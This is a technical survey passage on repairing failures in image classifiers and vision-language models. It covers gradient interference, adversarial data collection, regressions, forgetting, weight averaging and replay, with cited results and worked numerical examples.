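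A short calculation shows why a repair can help one untrained slice and harm another. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Call the gradient on the repaired slice $g_S$ and the gradient on some other slice $g_T$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_S$. If the step is small, the loss on the other slice changes by about

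$$\Delta L_T \approx -\eta\, g_S \cdot g_T = -\eta\, \lVert g_S\rVert\, \lVert g_T\rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The loss on *T* falls when the gradients point in similar directions and rises when they point in opposing ones.

If the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient has length 2 on snowy stop signs and 1.5 on each of two other slices, then a gradient step on the snowy stop signs lowers their loss by about 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04.

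- For muddy stop signs, suppose the cosine is 0.6. The loss changes by −0.01 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.018, so this slice gets 45% of the benefit without any training images.
- For snow-covered red billboards, suppose the cosine is −0.2. The loss changes by +0.006, so the detector gets slightly worse at telling them from stop signs.

The harm per billboard image is small, but billboards may be more common than snowy signs. If snowy signs make up 2% of inputs and billboards 20%, the step's improvement on signs lowers the average loss by 0.0008, while the higher loss on billboards raises it by 0.0012.

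The formula also limits what reweighting existing data can achieve. Suppose ordinary training has run until the average loss stops falling. The average gradient is then zero, so if the slice has share *p* of the training data and the gradient on everything else is $g_R$,

$$p\,g_S + (1-p)\,g_R = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_R = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,g_S$$

The average gradient on the other data points in exactly the opposite direction from the slice's. With *p* at 2%, it is only about a fiftieth as long, so the model gets only slightly worse on each other example on average. But there are 49 times as many of them, and the total harm cancels the slice's gain. A repair can therefore lower the average loss only if something in this setup doesn't hold, for example because the repair adds new images, the original training stopped early, or the model's users send a different mix of inputs. Large models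 rarely reach a point where the gradient is zero, so for them the cancellation is only approximate. Individual slices within the other data can still benefit.

The approximation fails when steps are large. The next term in the expansion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_S^{\top} H_T\, g_S$$

where $H_T$ describes how the loss on *T* curves. If the curvature along $g_S$ is 50, this term adds 0.01 to the loss on muddy signs and cancels more than half of their gain. At five times the learning rate, the predicted gain grows fivefold to 0.09, but the curvature term grows 25-fold to 0.25, and the step now harms the slice that it was supposed to help.

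It also fails over long runs, because the gradients change as the weights do. Slices whose gradients align at the start may have opposing gradients after a thousand steps, once the model has fitted what the slices have in common and begins to memorise details. AdamW, the optimiser that Qi and Wang used for their 1,500 updates, rescales the step for each weight, so the inner product should be taken between *T*'s gradient and the actual update. With LoRA, only the gradients of the small added matrices count. A lower loss may not change any answers, since a model can become more confident in those it already got right.

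The experiments fit this account, although they measured accuracy, not gradients. After HiBug2's small classifier trained on sitting white teddy bears, accuracy rose on slices that overlapped with them and fell on slices that didn't. Negation is a clearer example of an update that helps some images and hurts others. "Is there no lamp in the image?" needs the answer "no" when a lamp is present and "yes" when it is absent. An update that makes "no" more likely whenever a question contains a negation lowers the loss on pictures with the lamp and raises it on pictures without one. An update that makes the model check for the lamp would lower the loss on both. Almost all the negations in Qi and Wang's repair data were about present objects, so the data rarely penalised the update based on wording.

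A developer can estimate these cosines before training by computing one gradient per slice on a few dozen labelled images, but only for slices that somebody has thought to list.

### Is data made from failures better than ordinary data?

Data from a search for failures costs more than ordinary data, so a dataset of the same size should improve the model more. The most careful tests of this come from work on text, where people write examples while a model answers them live, and try to make it fail. Researchers call this adversarial data collection.

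*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised study of a task where the answer to each question is a string of words from a short Wikipedia passage. The researchers randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write questions that would fool the language model BERT, questions that would fool another model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. All groups saw the same passages and got the same base pay, and those facing a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it. For each passage, the researchers took the questions that had fooled the model, then drew equal numbers at random from all the questions written to fool it and from those written with no model involved. The three resulting sets for BERT had about 11,300 questions each.

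The table shows the results of adding each set to the 23,100 questions BERT had already trained on. Each score is the percentage of answers that match exactly, averaged over three test sets that other researchers built to fool models and over 12 datasets from other domains.

| Added questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 20.2 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 22.7 | 29.3 |
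| Random questions from workers trying to fool BERT | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 19.1 | 35.4 |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT gave scores about 3.5 points higher on adversarial tests than training on ordinary questions, but about 6 points lower on the outside datasets. When BERT trained only on new questions, the ordinary ones gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 outside datasets. RoBERTa, a stronger model, averaged 46.6% on the outside datasets before any new questions were added to its training data. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered this to 42.2%, and adding ordinary ones raised it to 47.7%.

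One cause may be the mix of questions. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, the set that fooled BERT had 50 questions beginning with "when", against 148 in the ordinary set. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers stopped asking about them. Training on the failures alone then shifts the model towards a distribution with few date questions. Wrong labels, which concentrate among recorded failures, may be another cause. The researchers had about 20% of the questions checked, which would leave many wrongly labelled ones in the set. Either cause would explain why a random sample of the same workers' questions worked better than only the questions that fooled BERT.

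In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether more rounds of data collection would change the result. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph, and the researchers used only ten paragraphs so that they could run 20 rounds. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, one tried to fool a model that stayed fixed, and one tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round. At least three other people labelled each statement, and the researchers dropped statements without strong agreement, which left about 7,000 per group.

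For the test, researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs without any model involved. Ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial data collected against a regularly updated model reached 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial statements were also more varied and had fewer wording cues, but each cost about twice as much. Part of their benefit carried over to a newer model, ALBERT, which improved from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data and to 85.8% with adversarial data.

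The gain didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets for the same task, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy as the starting model. After many rounds, failure-seeking data was better within the domain where people searched for failures, without the losses outside it that Kaushik and colleagues found. The two studies differ in task, labelling, test sets and number of rounds, so comparing them doesn't show why their results differ.

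Vision experiments with a matched control show a similar drop in benefit with distance from the targeted slice. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, of failure-seeking data over the same or nearly the same amount of ordinary data.

| Study | Near the failures | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (image classifier) | 8.7, new images of the same topics | 1.9, out-of-distribution sets |
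| Qi and Wang (VLM) | 8.5, held-out failures | 0.8, unconditioned pairs of the same types |
| Kaushik and colleagues (text, BERT) | 3.5, adversarial tests | −6.1, outside datasets |
| Wallace and colleagues (text) | about 5.5, same paragraphs | about 0, outside test sets |

The controls differ in strictness. Gao and colleagues compared hard images with easy ones, while Qi and Wang drew the data for both arms from the same generator and filtered it with the same judges. HiBug2 and VisionPsy-Nano beat random data by smaller margins, at most 2.8 points.

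Even the 8.5-point lead on held-out failures is partly due to the wording of the questions. Much of it came from questions that deny the existence of an object that is in the picture. The targeted model got more of these right than the control, although the control had trained on more of them. When a black image replaced the photograph, the targeted model answered 63.9% of these questions correctly and the control 7.6%. In the mined failures, the answer was easier to guess from the question, and learning to guess it helps only on other mined failures.

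### From one natural shift to another

A natural distribution shift is a change in where unmodified photographs come from, such as a new country, camera or collection method. Research on these shifts mostly concerns general training methods rather than repairs of discovered failures, but it provides the most evidence on whether fixing one weakness helps with others.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They separated real robustness from general accuracy, because a model that is better on ordinary images is usually better on shifted ones too. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones, and defined *effective robustness* as the accuracy beyond that prediction:

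$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on ordinary images. Most methods designed to make models robust had an effective robustness near zero on natural shifts, even when they worked well against artificial noise or blur. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several shifts, and it did not help reliably. One model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the predicted accuracy. In the best case, the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNet V2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

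In AdaVision's results, the targeted and generic arms were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet images of the six repaired classes, so higher ordinary accuracy can't explain the targeted arm's lead on the out-of-distribution sets. Both arms improved on the original model on those ordinary images by much more than they differed from each other, which probably explains part of their shared gain on the out-of-distribution sets.

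Gains on test sets built from failures need careful interpretation. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because one older model, a ResNet-50, misclassified them, so a repaired model can gain a lot on it from a small general improvement. Among models more accurate than that ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) found more transfer, but only to some shifts. They trained a ResNet-50 on distorted copies of its training images. AugMix combines simple changes such as shifting an image and reducing its colours. Style transfer repaints images with the textures of artworks, and DeepAugment passes them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. The first two columns of the table give error rates on ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions)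 and on French storefronts, so lower is better. The third gives mean average precision on clothing photographs, averaged over eight changes such as heavier occlusion or a closer zoom, so higher is better.

| Training | Renditions, error | French storefronts, error | Clothing, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
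| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 59.1 | 56.3 |

All three methods cut the error on renditions by five or six points. None helped much on French storefronts, where the ordinary model made about twice as many errors as on North American ones, and two made the error worse. The gains on shifted clothing photographs were no larger than those on unshifted ones. Distorting textures pushes a classifier to rely on shape, which helps it recognise an embroidered dog but teaches it nothing about French storefronts. The gradients from the distorted images were presumably aligned with those from the renditions and nearly perpendicular to those from the storefronts, although nobody measured this.

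The two groups disagreed about artificial distortions. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to them barely predicted robustness on ImageNet V2, while Hendrycks and colleagues found that every method that helped with artificial blur also helped with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. The results are compatible because a fix carries over when the new images share the property it targeted, and ImageNet V2 isn't blurry.

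Later work has not found a fix that works everywhere. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that accuracy generally falls further as shifts combine, and that a spurious cue alone is harder for models than several other shifts together. Large pretrained models did well on its controlled datasets but often less well on real-world ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models on naturally difficult images, found that targeted methods could improve robustness, often with trade-offs.

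*TTRV* (2025), which continues to train a VLM by reinforcement learning while it is in use, has the most favourable recent result. Training on ImageNet V2 raised accuracy by 15.9 points on ImageNet-R and by 5.6 on ImageNet-A, and training on ImageNet-A raised it by 13.1 points on ImageNet V2. However, training on food photographs also raised the score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, by 2.5 points, which better food recognition is unlikely to explain. The training may have improved something all these tests share, such as how the model formats its answers or picks from a list of options. A control arm trained on unrelated images would show how much of the 15.9-point gain comes from this.

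## What does a repair cost elsewhere, and how can the cost be reduced?

Fine-tuning a detector on snowy stop signs changes weights that it also uses to find pedestrians, traffic lights and signs in clear weather, so it can get worse at finding them. This doesn't always lower average accuracy, because the same training usually fixes other errors, which can offset the new ones.

### Regressions behind an unchanged average

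Let *F* be the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong before a repair and right after it, and let *R* be the share that it gets right before and wrong after. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = F - R$$

*R* is the *regression rate*. Researchers usually call the regressions themselves "negative flips".

Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test photographs correctly. A repair fixes 300 of its 1,000 errors, mostly on signs under snow, but introduces 300 new errors on signs at dusk. Accuracy stays at 90%, even though 3% of all the photographs went from right to wrong. Comparing the two accuracy scores would not reveal this, but a developer who saved the model's answer to every photograph before and after the repair can list all 300 regressions without further testing.

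Some regressions have nothing to do with the repair, because two training runs on the same data with different random starting weights produce models that err on different images. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two ResNet-152 classifiers that both scored 78.3% on ImageNet and found that they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one model with the other causes new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy. For two runs of the smaller ResNet-18, the measured rate of new errors was 6.4%.

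Chance differences between training runs matter for repairs that retrain from scratch, such as SafeFix. Its largest lead over HiBug on ImageNet10 was 21 of 2,600 images. If retraining a ResNet-18 breaks 6.4% of answers and fixes another 6.4% there too, about 167 images flip in each direction by chance. The net difference between two equally good models then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{167+167} \approx 18$ images, so a lead of 21 could easily be chance.

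Fine-tuning an existing model breaks somewhat fewer images than retraining from scratch. Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the images in each ImageNet class and then fine-tuned it on all of them. Its error rate fell from 28.58% to 24.92%, but 3.28% of the validation images went from correct to wrong. Fine-tuning therefore fixed about 6.9% of the images and broke nearly one for every two it fixed. Retraining from scratch on the same images broke 3.98%, although the new model was more accurate overall (23.65% error). The added images came from the same source as the old ones, which is a gentler change than training on one unusual slice of data.

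Even when average accuracy falls, the drop understates the number of regressions. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that fine-tuning lowered a text model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 46.2% to 39.7%. That is a net loss of 6.5 points, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong. The fine-tuned model also gave shorter answers, much as Qi and Wang's repaired model did on two-image questions.

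An update can also make a model less robust to attack on an input it still classifies correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) separately counts these losses of robustness, which ordinary accuracy tests would miss.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

One way to preserve what a model could already do is to retrain only its last layer, which leaves the features unchanged. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why retraining all the layers can do worse on unfamiliar images even when it does better on familiar ones.

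A tiny model shows the mechanism. It computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight *v*. The correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has found the perfect feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The model only has to learn *v*, whose correct value is 1. But $x_2$ is zero in every training example.

- Training only the last layer gives *v* = 1, which is right for every input, including those with a nonzero $x_2$.
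- Training both layers from *v* = 0 changes *v* and $b_1$ together. It never changes $b_2$, because an input of zero produces no gradient. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, and training ends when $v\,b_1 = 1$. That happens at $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$.

The second model fits the training data perfectly, but given an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. Its features changed only in the directions that the training data covered, so a single last layer no longer works for both those directions and the others.

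Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. As the pretrained features approach perfection, last-layer training's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. This holds throughout training, so stopping full fine-tuning early doesn't help in their setting. When the pretrained features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on data like the training data, because it can improve the features.

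Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune all the layers. The last layer already fits the training data when the lower layers start to change, so the small remaining error changes the features little. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six training datasets and ten shifted test sets.

| Method | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
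| Train the last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Even choosing the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted images raised full fine-tuning's accuracy to only 61.3%. Full fine-tuning did beat last-layer training on ImageNet V2 and CIFAR-10.1, the two test sets that closely imitate the original data. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor. On satellite images, fine-tuning all layers from the start scored 56.5% on familiar regions, compared with 51.8% for the two-step method.

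In measurements, full fine-tuning did distort features, but less unevenly than expected from the tiny model. On one animal dataset, it moved the features of familiar images only 13% further than those of shifted ones. The two-step method moved both about a twentieth as far.

The method needs good pretrained features but no list of abilities to protect. However, it mainly helps models that need a new last layer, and most repairs keep the old one, which already works. In the tiny model, that is like starting at *v* = 1, where fine-tuning changes nothing. Real models can lose robustness even when they start with a working last layer. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP starting from its own text-based classifier, and its average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

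### Forgetting in vision-language models

Losing old abilities during new training is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Zhai, Tong and colleagues studied it in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) by using VLMs as image classifiers. They fine-tuned LLaVA on one of four datasets, such as handwritten digits or small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on all four. They kept the image encoder frozen and trained either the layer that connects it to the language model or that layer plus a LoRA correction to the language model.

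Early in training, learning one dataset improved accuracy on the others, probably because the language model got better at using the encoder's output. With more training, accuracy on the other datasets dropped, and after three epochs the fine-tuned models ignored the question and answered in the vocabulary of the training set. Testing a repair only at the end of training could therefore miss a better version from earlier in the run. Accuracy still dropped when the encoder was frozen, so the cause must have been changes in the language model or the connecting layer.

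Newer models still forget when they are fine-tuned. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) taught models five skills in sequence, including bird identification, counting and reading clocks, while tracking eight general benchmarks. Plain fine-tuning lowered the general scores, but some models partly recovered after training on the next skill. The models regained this information without being taught it again, so it can't have been erased, and part of the loss probably came from how they answered.

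LoRA trains few weights, but that alone doesn't prevent forgetting. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on one medical dataset and then on pathology images for 15 epochs. Performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50% with ordinary LoRA, more than 20% with a version that splits the correction among several specialised parts, and 5% with the paper's proposed method. So when a team repairs one slice after another, the second repair can undo the first.

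The most extreme case comes from teaching VLMs to control robots. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE's yes/no questions fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot movements alone. Random guessing would score far higher under most scoring rules, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes movements in ordinary words and trains with LoRA, and its model's scores on visual questions fell only slightly. The paper credits LoRA with most of the protection because a variant without the wording change kept similar scores. The pathology result suggests that this protection depends on the new data and the length of training.

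### When one class gains and its neighbour loses

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on particular classes falls. The best-studied cause is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. A common kind, random resized cropping, cuts out a random part of the image and enlarges it. The standard setting allows crops as small as 8% of the image.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, showed that settings tuned for average accuracy can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes. In one case, adding random cropping to a network's ImageNet pretraining reduced its accuracy on one species from 70% to 30% when the network was later used on photographs of plants and animals.

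*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2024) explains how this happens. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". The network learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy on the separate class "wheel" drops. The table compares training policies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with accuracy in percent.

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
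|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (crops down to 8%) | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Mild (crops down to 60%) | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| Strong, but no cropping for the classes that lost accuracy | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Strong, but adjusted for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

The third policy, the obvious fix that Balestriero and colleagues had already tried, made the damaged classes much worse. Leaving "wheel" images uncropped doesn't change the cropped images of cars that are labelled "car". The last policy adjusts the cropping of "car" images instead, which recovers almost half of the five-point gap and lowers average accuracy by 0.11 points. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and the researchers used those same images both to choose the worst-hit classes and to measure the gap.

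Ambiguous labels also cause much of the apparent harm. ImageNet has both a "sunglass" and a "sunglasses" class, and a training change can shift a model's predictions from one to the other without making it worse at recognizing objects. When Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues accepted every plausible label for an image, the accuracy loss on the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from about five points to one. They estimate that 53% of the confusions on the affected classes are between closely related objects such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% between objects that appear together, 16% between practically identical classes and 10% between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

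A repair that adds pictures of signs almost buried in snow, all labelled "stop sign", could lead the model to mistake other snow-covered signs for stop signs, just as the cropped cars led it to mistake wheels for cars. Accuracy on stop signs would not reveal this error. The developer has to count false positives for the repaired class and check its closest lookalikes, as Gao and colleagues did with AdaVision's control topics. A person should also look at the regressions, since the correct label may be debatable in some of them.

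### Averaging the old and new weights

Instead of changing how the model trains, a developer can pull it part of the way back afterwards. WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues propose, fine-tunes a model as usual and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_1$ are the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The researchers recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. The result is a single model of the same size, so running it takes no extra compute. The table shows the effect on a large CLIP model that they fine-tuned on ImageNet, with accuracy in percent.

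| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Average of the two | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The averaged model beat both of its parents in every column. If the two models differ only in their last layer, this can work because averaging their weights is the same as averaging their outputs. The original model was more confident on most shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet images, so the averaged output tended to follow the better model in each case.

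When fine-tuning changes all layers, that equality no longer holds. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points gives a model no better than chance. But averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original and stayed close enough to it that accuracy remains high along the straight line between their weights.

Averaging the old and new weights also reduces the risk of choosing poor training settings. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but differed by up to eight points on shifted images, and testing on ImageNet would not have shown which to prefer. The averaged models matched or beat the best results the researchers could get by tuning the settings.

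For a LoRA repair, the average takes a particularly simple form:

$$(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha(W_0 + BA) = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

A developer can therefore turn a finished repair up or down by scaling the correction, without training again.

WiSE-FT doesn't require a list of the abilities to protect or examples of them. However, it was tested only on image classification, using whole datasets rather than narrow slices, so the tests don't show how much of a small repair remains halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights. Researchers have since used the method on language models, for example in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025).

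### Choosing the mixture for a particular repair

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, adapted the idea to repairs. Their method, PAINT, has two steps:

1. Fine-tune CLIP on the task where it does badly, keeping the classifier that CLIP builds from the class names, so that the model can still handle any set of classes.
2. Try different values of $\alpha$ and keep the one with the best average accuracy on two validation sets, one from the task under repair and one from a task that the model already does well.

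The PAINT researchers mostly used ImageNet as the task to protect. On nine tasks, including traffic signs, house numbers and satellite images, PAINT raised accuracy by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The best mixture hardly changed when they protected a different dataset, such as food photographs. PAINT gave the same trade-off between old and new abilities as stopping early, penalising movement away from the original weights or changing the learning rate, but it needed only one training run.

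Patching usually improved accuracy on related tasks too. When the researchers split a dataset's classes in half and patched on one half, accuracy on the other half rose in all nine cases, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. They also tested eight pairs of datasets, and patching on one dataset raised accuracy on the other in seven of them. For example, patching on one collection of traffic-sign photographs raised accuracy on a German collection from 50.6% to 69.8%. In the remaining pair, patching on one satellite collection lowered accuracy on another by 1.3 points.

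Synthetic training data also worked in one test. CLIP may call a cat a dog if the picture has a note reading "dog" on it, so the researchers patched the model using scenes to which a program had added wrong labels. Accuracy rose by 41 points on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes, while accuracy on ImageNet again fell by less than one point.

A loss of one point on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is a net loss of 500 images, and the number that regressed may be much larger. The researchers don't break these losses down by class. The rule for choosing $\alpha$ also gives the repaired task and the protected task equal weight, which suits a developer who cares equally about both. A slice that makes up 2% of inputs calls for a different choice, as these invented figures show:

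| α | Accuracy on the slice | Accuracy on everything else | Average with equal weights | Average with the slice at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 89.4 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 89.8 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 92 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

The full repair scores best under equal weights, even though it makes the model worse in use than no repair. When the weights match actual use, $\alpha$ = 0.5 scores best.

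PAINT worked better on larger models and worse on ResNets than on vision transformers of similar size. Losses build up over repeated repairs. When the researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP model on the nine tasks one after another, its average over old and new tasks ended 4.6 points below the unrepaired model. Averaging the weights after each task turned that into a gain of 11 points. Training on all nine tasks at once did best, and for the large model it came within half a point of using a separate specialist model for each task. A team that repairs a model in rounds should therefore keep the data from earlier rounds and train on all of it together.

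### Replay with the old model's answers

Replay protects abilities by continuing to train on them. The replay examples can carry labels from a dataset or the original model's own answers, and the two act differently. Suppose a program samples an answer *y* to each replay question at random from the original model's distribution *p*. The average push on the weights at the start of training is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla \sum_y p(y\mid x) = 0$$

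because probabilities always add up to 1. The model's own answers exert no pull until the repair data start to change its behaviour, and then they pull it back. Dataset labels pull from the first step, including towards the dataset's style, such as one-word answers. The equality holds only for randomly sampled answers. Training on the single most likely answer also makes the model more confident.

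Yan, Xiong and colleagues tested a close relative of this for image classifiers, called *focal distillation*. The new model learns from the labels as usual and pays a penalty when its scores *z* differ from the old model's, with an extra penalty on images that the old model got right:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \sum_i \left(w_{\text{all}} + w_{\text{right}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{old model right on } i]\right)\tfrac12\lVert z_{\text{new}}(x_i) - z_{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

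The table gives results for training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet a second time, in percent.

| Weight on all images | Extra weight where the old model was right | Error rate of the new model | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55 | 6.94 |

Copying the old model only on images it got right worked poorly, and so did giving those images too much weight. The best weighting cut regressions by almost two thirds at nearly the same error rate. A simpler approach, which gives more weight to images the old model got right but keeps their ordinary labels, cut regressions only to 5.72% on ImageNet and raised them from 7.77% to 11.07% on photographs of plants and animals. The old model's scores evidently carry information that the labels lack.

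In the fine-tuning experiment with twice as much data, focal distillation lowered the regression rate from 3.28% to 2.39% and left the error rate almost unchanged. The new model must therefore have fixed fewer errors, about 5.9% of images instead of 6.9%, because keeping a model close to its old behaviour also preserves its mistakes.

Reinforcement learning also trains a VLM on its own sampled answers and may cause less forgetting for a similar reason. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a series of tasks. Performance on earlier tasks collapsed with ordinary supervised training but declined much less with reinforcement learning. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) attributes the difference to the data, since the model's own samples are close to what it would have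 generated anyway.

A repair made with reinforcement learning may still wear off when ordinary training follows, though the evidence here comes from researchers promoting a rival method. *VisMem* (2025) followed two VLMs trained with reinforcement learning through four further stages of training. Their initial gains of 11.8% and 10.9% over the original model shrank to less than 0.5%.

Replay requires more advance knowledge than the other remedies, because it needs examples of every ability the developer wants to keep. A large number of examples is not enough by itself. In the robot experiment, mixing general visual questions and movement data in equal amounts did not prevent the collapse, and *Actions as Language* points to another robot model that performed poorly on visual questions despite such mixing. *AWARe* (2026) tries to reduce the dependence on replay by freezing weights chosen by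 how strongly they are activated. It reports that Qwen2.5-VL kept more of its general ability after medical training with this method than with the other fine-tuning methods tested.

The replay examples also have to cover the format of the tasks to be protected, as Qi and Wang's losses on two-image questions showed.

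## Do repairs move failures to places the search does not look?

Suppose a team repairs its detector on snowy stop signs, searches again and finds that the detector misses signs at dusk. This could be any of three things:

- A *missed failure*. The detector never handled dusk well, and nobody tried dusk in the first search.
- An *unmasked failure*. The detector never handled dusk well and the first search turned up a few cases, but snow caused so many more that dusk was far down the list.
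- *Displacement*. The detector used to find signs at dusk, and the repair made it stop.

A missed or unmasked failure goes on the list for the next round. Displacement means that the repair itself has to change.

To tell an old failure from a new one, the team can run the original detector on the same dusk images. If it misses those signs too, the failure is old, and the team can check the log of the first search to see whether anyone had found it. If the original detector finds the signs, the team still has to rule out chance differences between training runs by running both the repair and the control arm several times. If the control arm also fails at dusk, the cause is further training of any kind rather than the targeted data.

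*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found a failure that had stayed hidden for years in models trained on ImageNet. Many ImageNet training photographs of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. When the researchers laid a similar transparent watermark over every validation image, creating a test set called ImageNet-W, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the model became much more likely to answer "carton". None of the original validation images of cartons has the watermark, so ordinary testing could not have shown this.

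*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a case of unmasking. Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with a second cue, a stock-photo watermark that agreed with the correct label 90% of the time, and the classifier relied on both the background and the watermark. In one run, an automatic search through the classifier's mistakes found only the background. A second search found the watermark after the reliance on the background had been repaired. Without the original model for comparison, a developer might have blamed the repair for the reliance on the watermark.

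### How a successful repair can add errors

Suppose a discovery method can reach only 10% of a detector's inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the errors before and after a repair are:

| Region | Inputs | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 50 (5%) |
| Not searched | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 720 (8%) |
| All | 10,000 | 750 (7.5%) | 770 (7.7%) |

The repair removed 250 errors but added 270 elsewhere, so the detector makes 20 more errors than before. A team that repeats the search would still find 83% fewer failures. Any rise of more than 2.8 points in the error rate on the unsearched inputs would have outweighed the gain.

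Repeating the search can't reveal this, because every input it returns comes from the same 10%. The result would be the same whether the error rate elsewhere had stayed at 5%, fallen to 2% or risen to 20%. More inputs from that 10% would only measure the error there more precisely.

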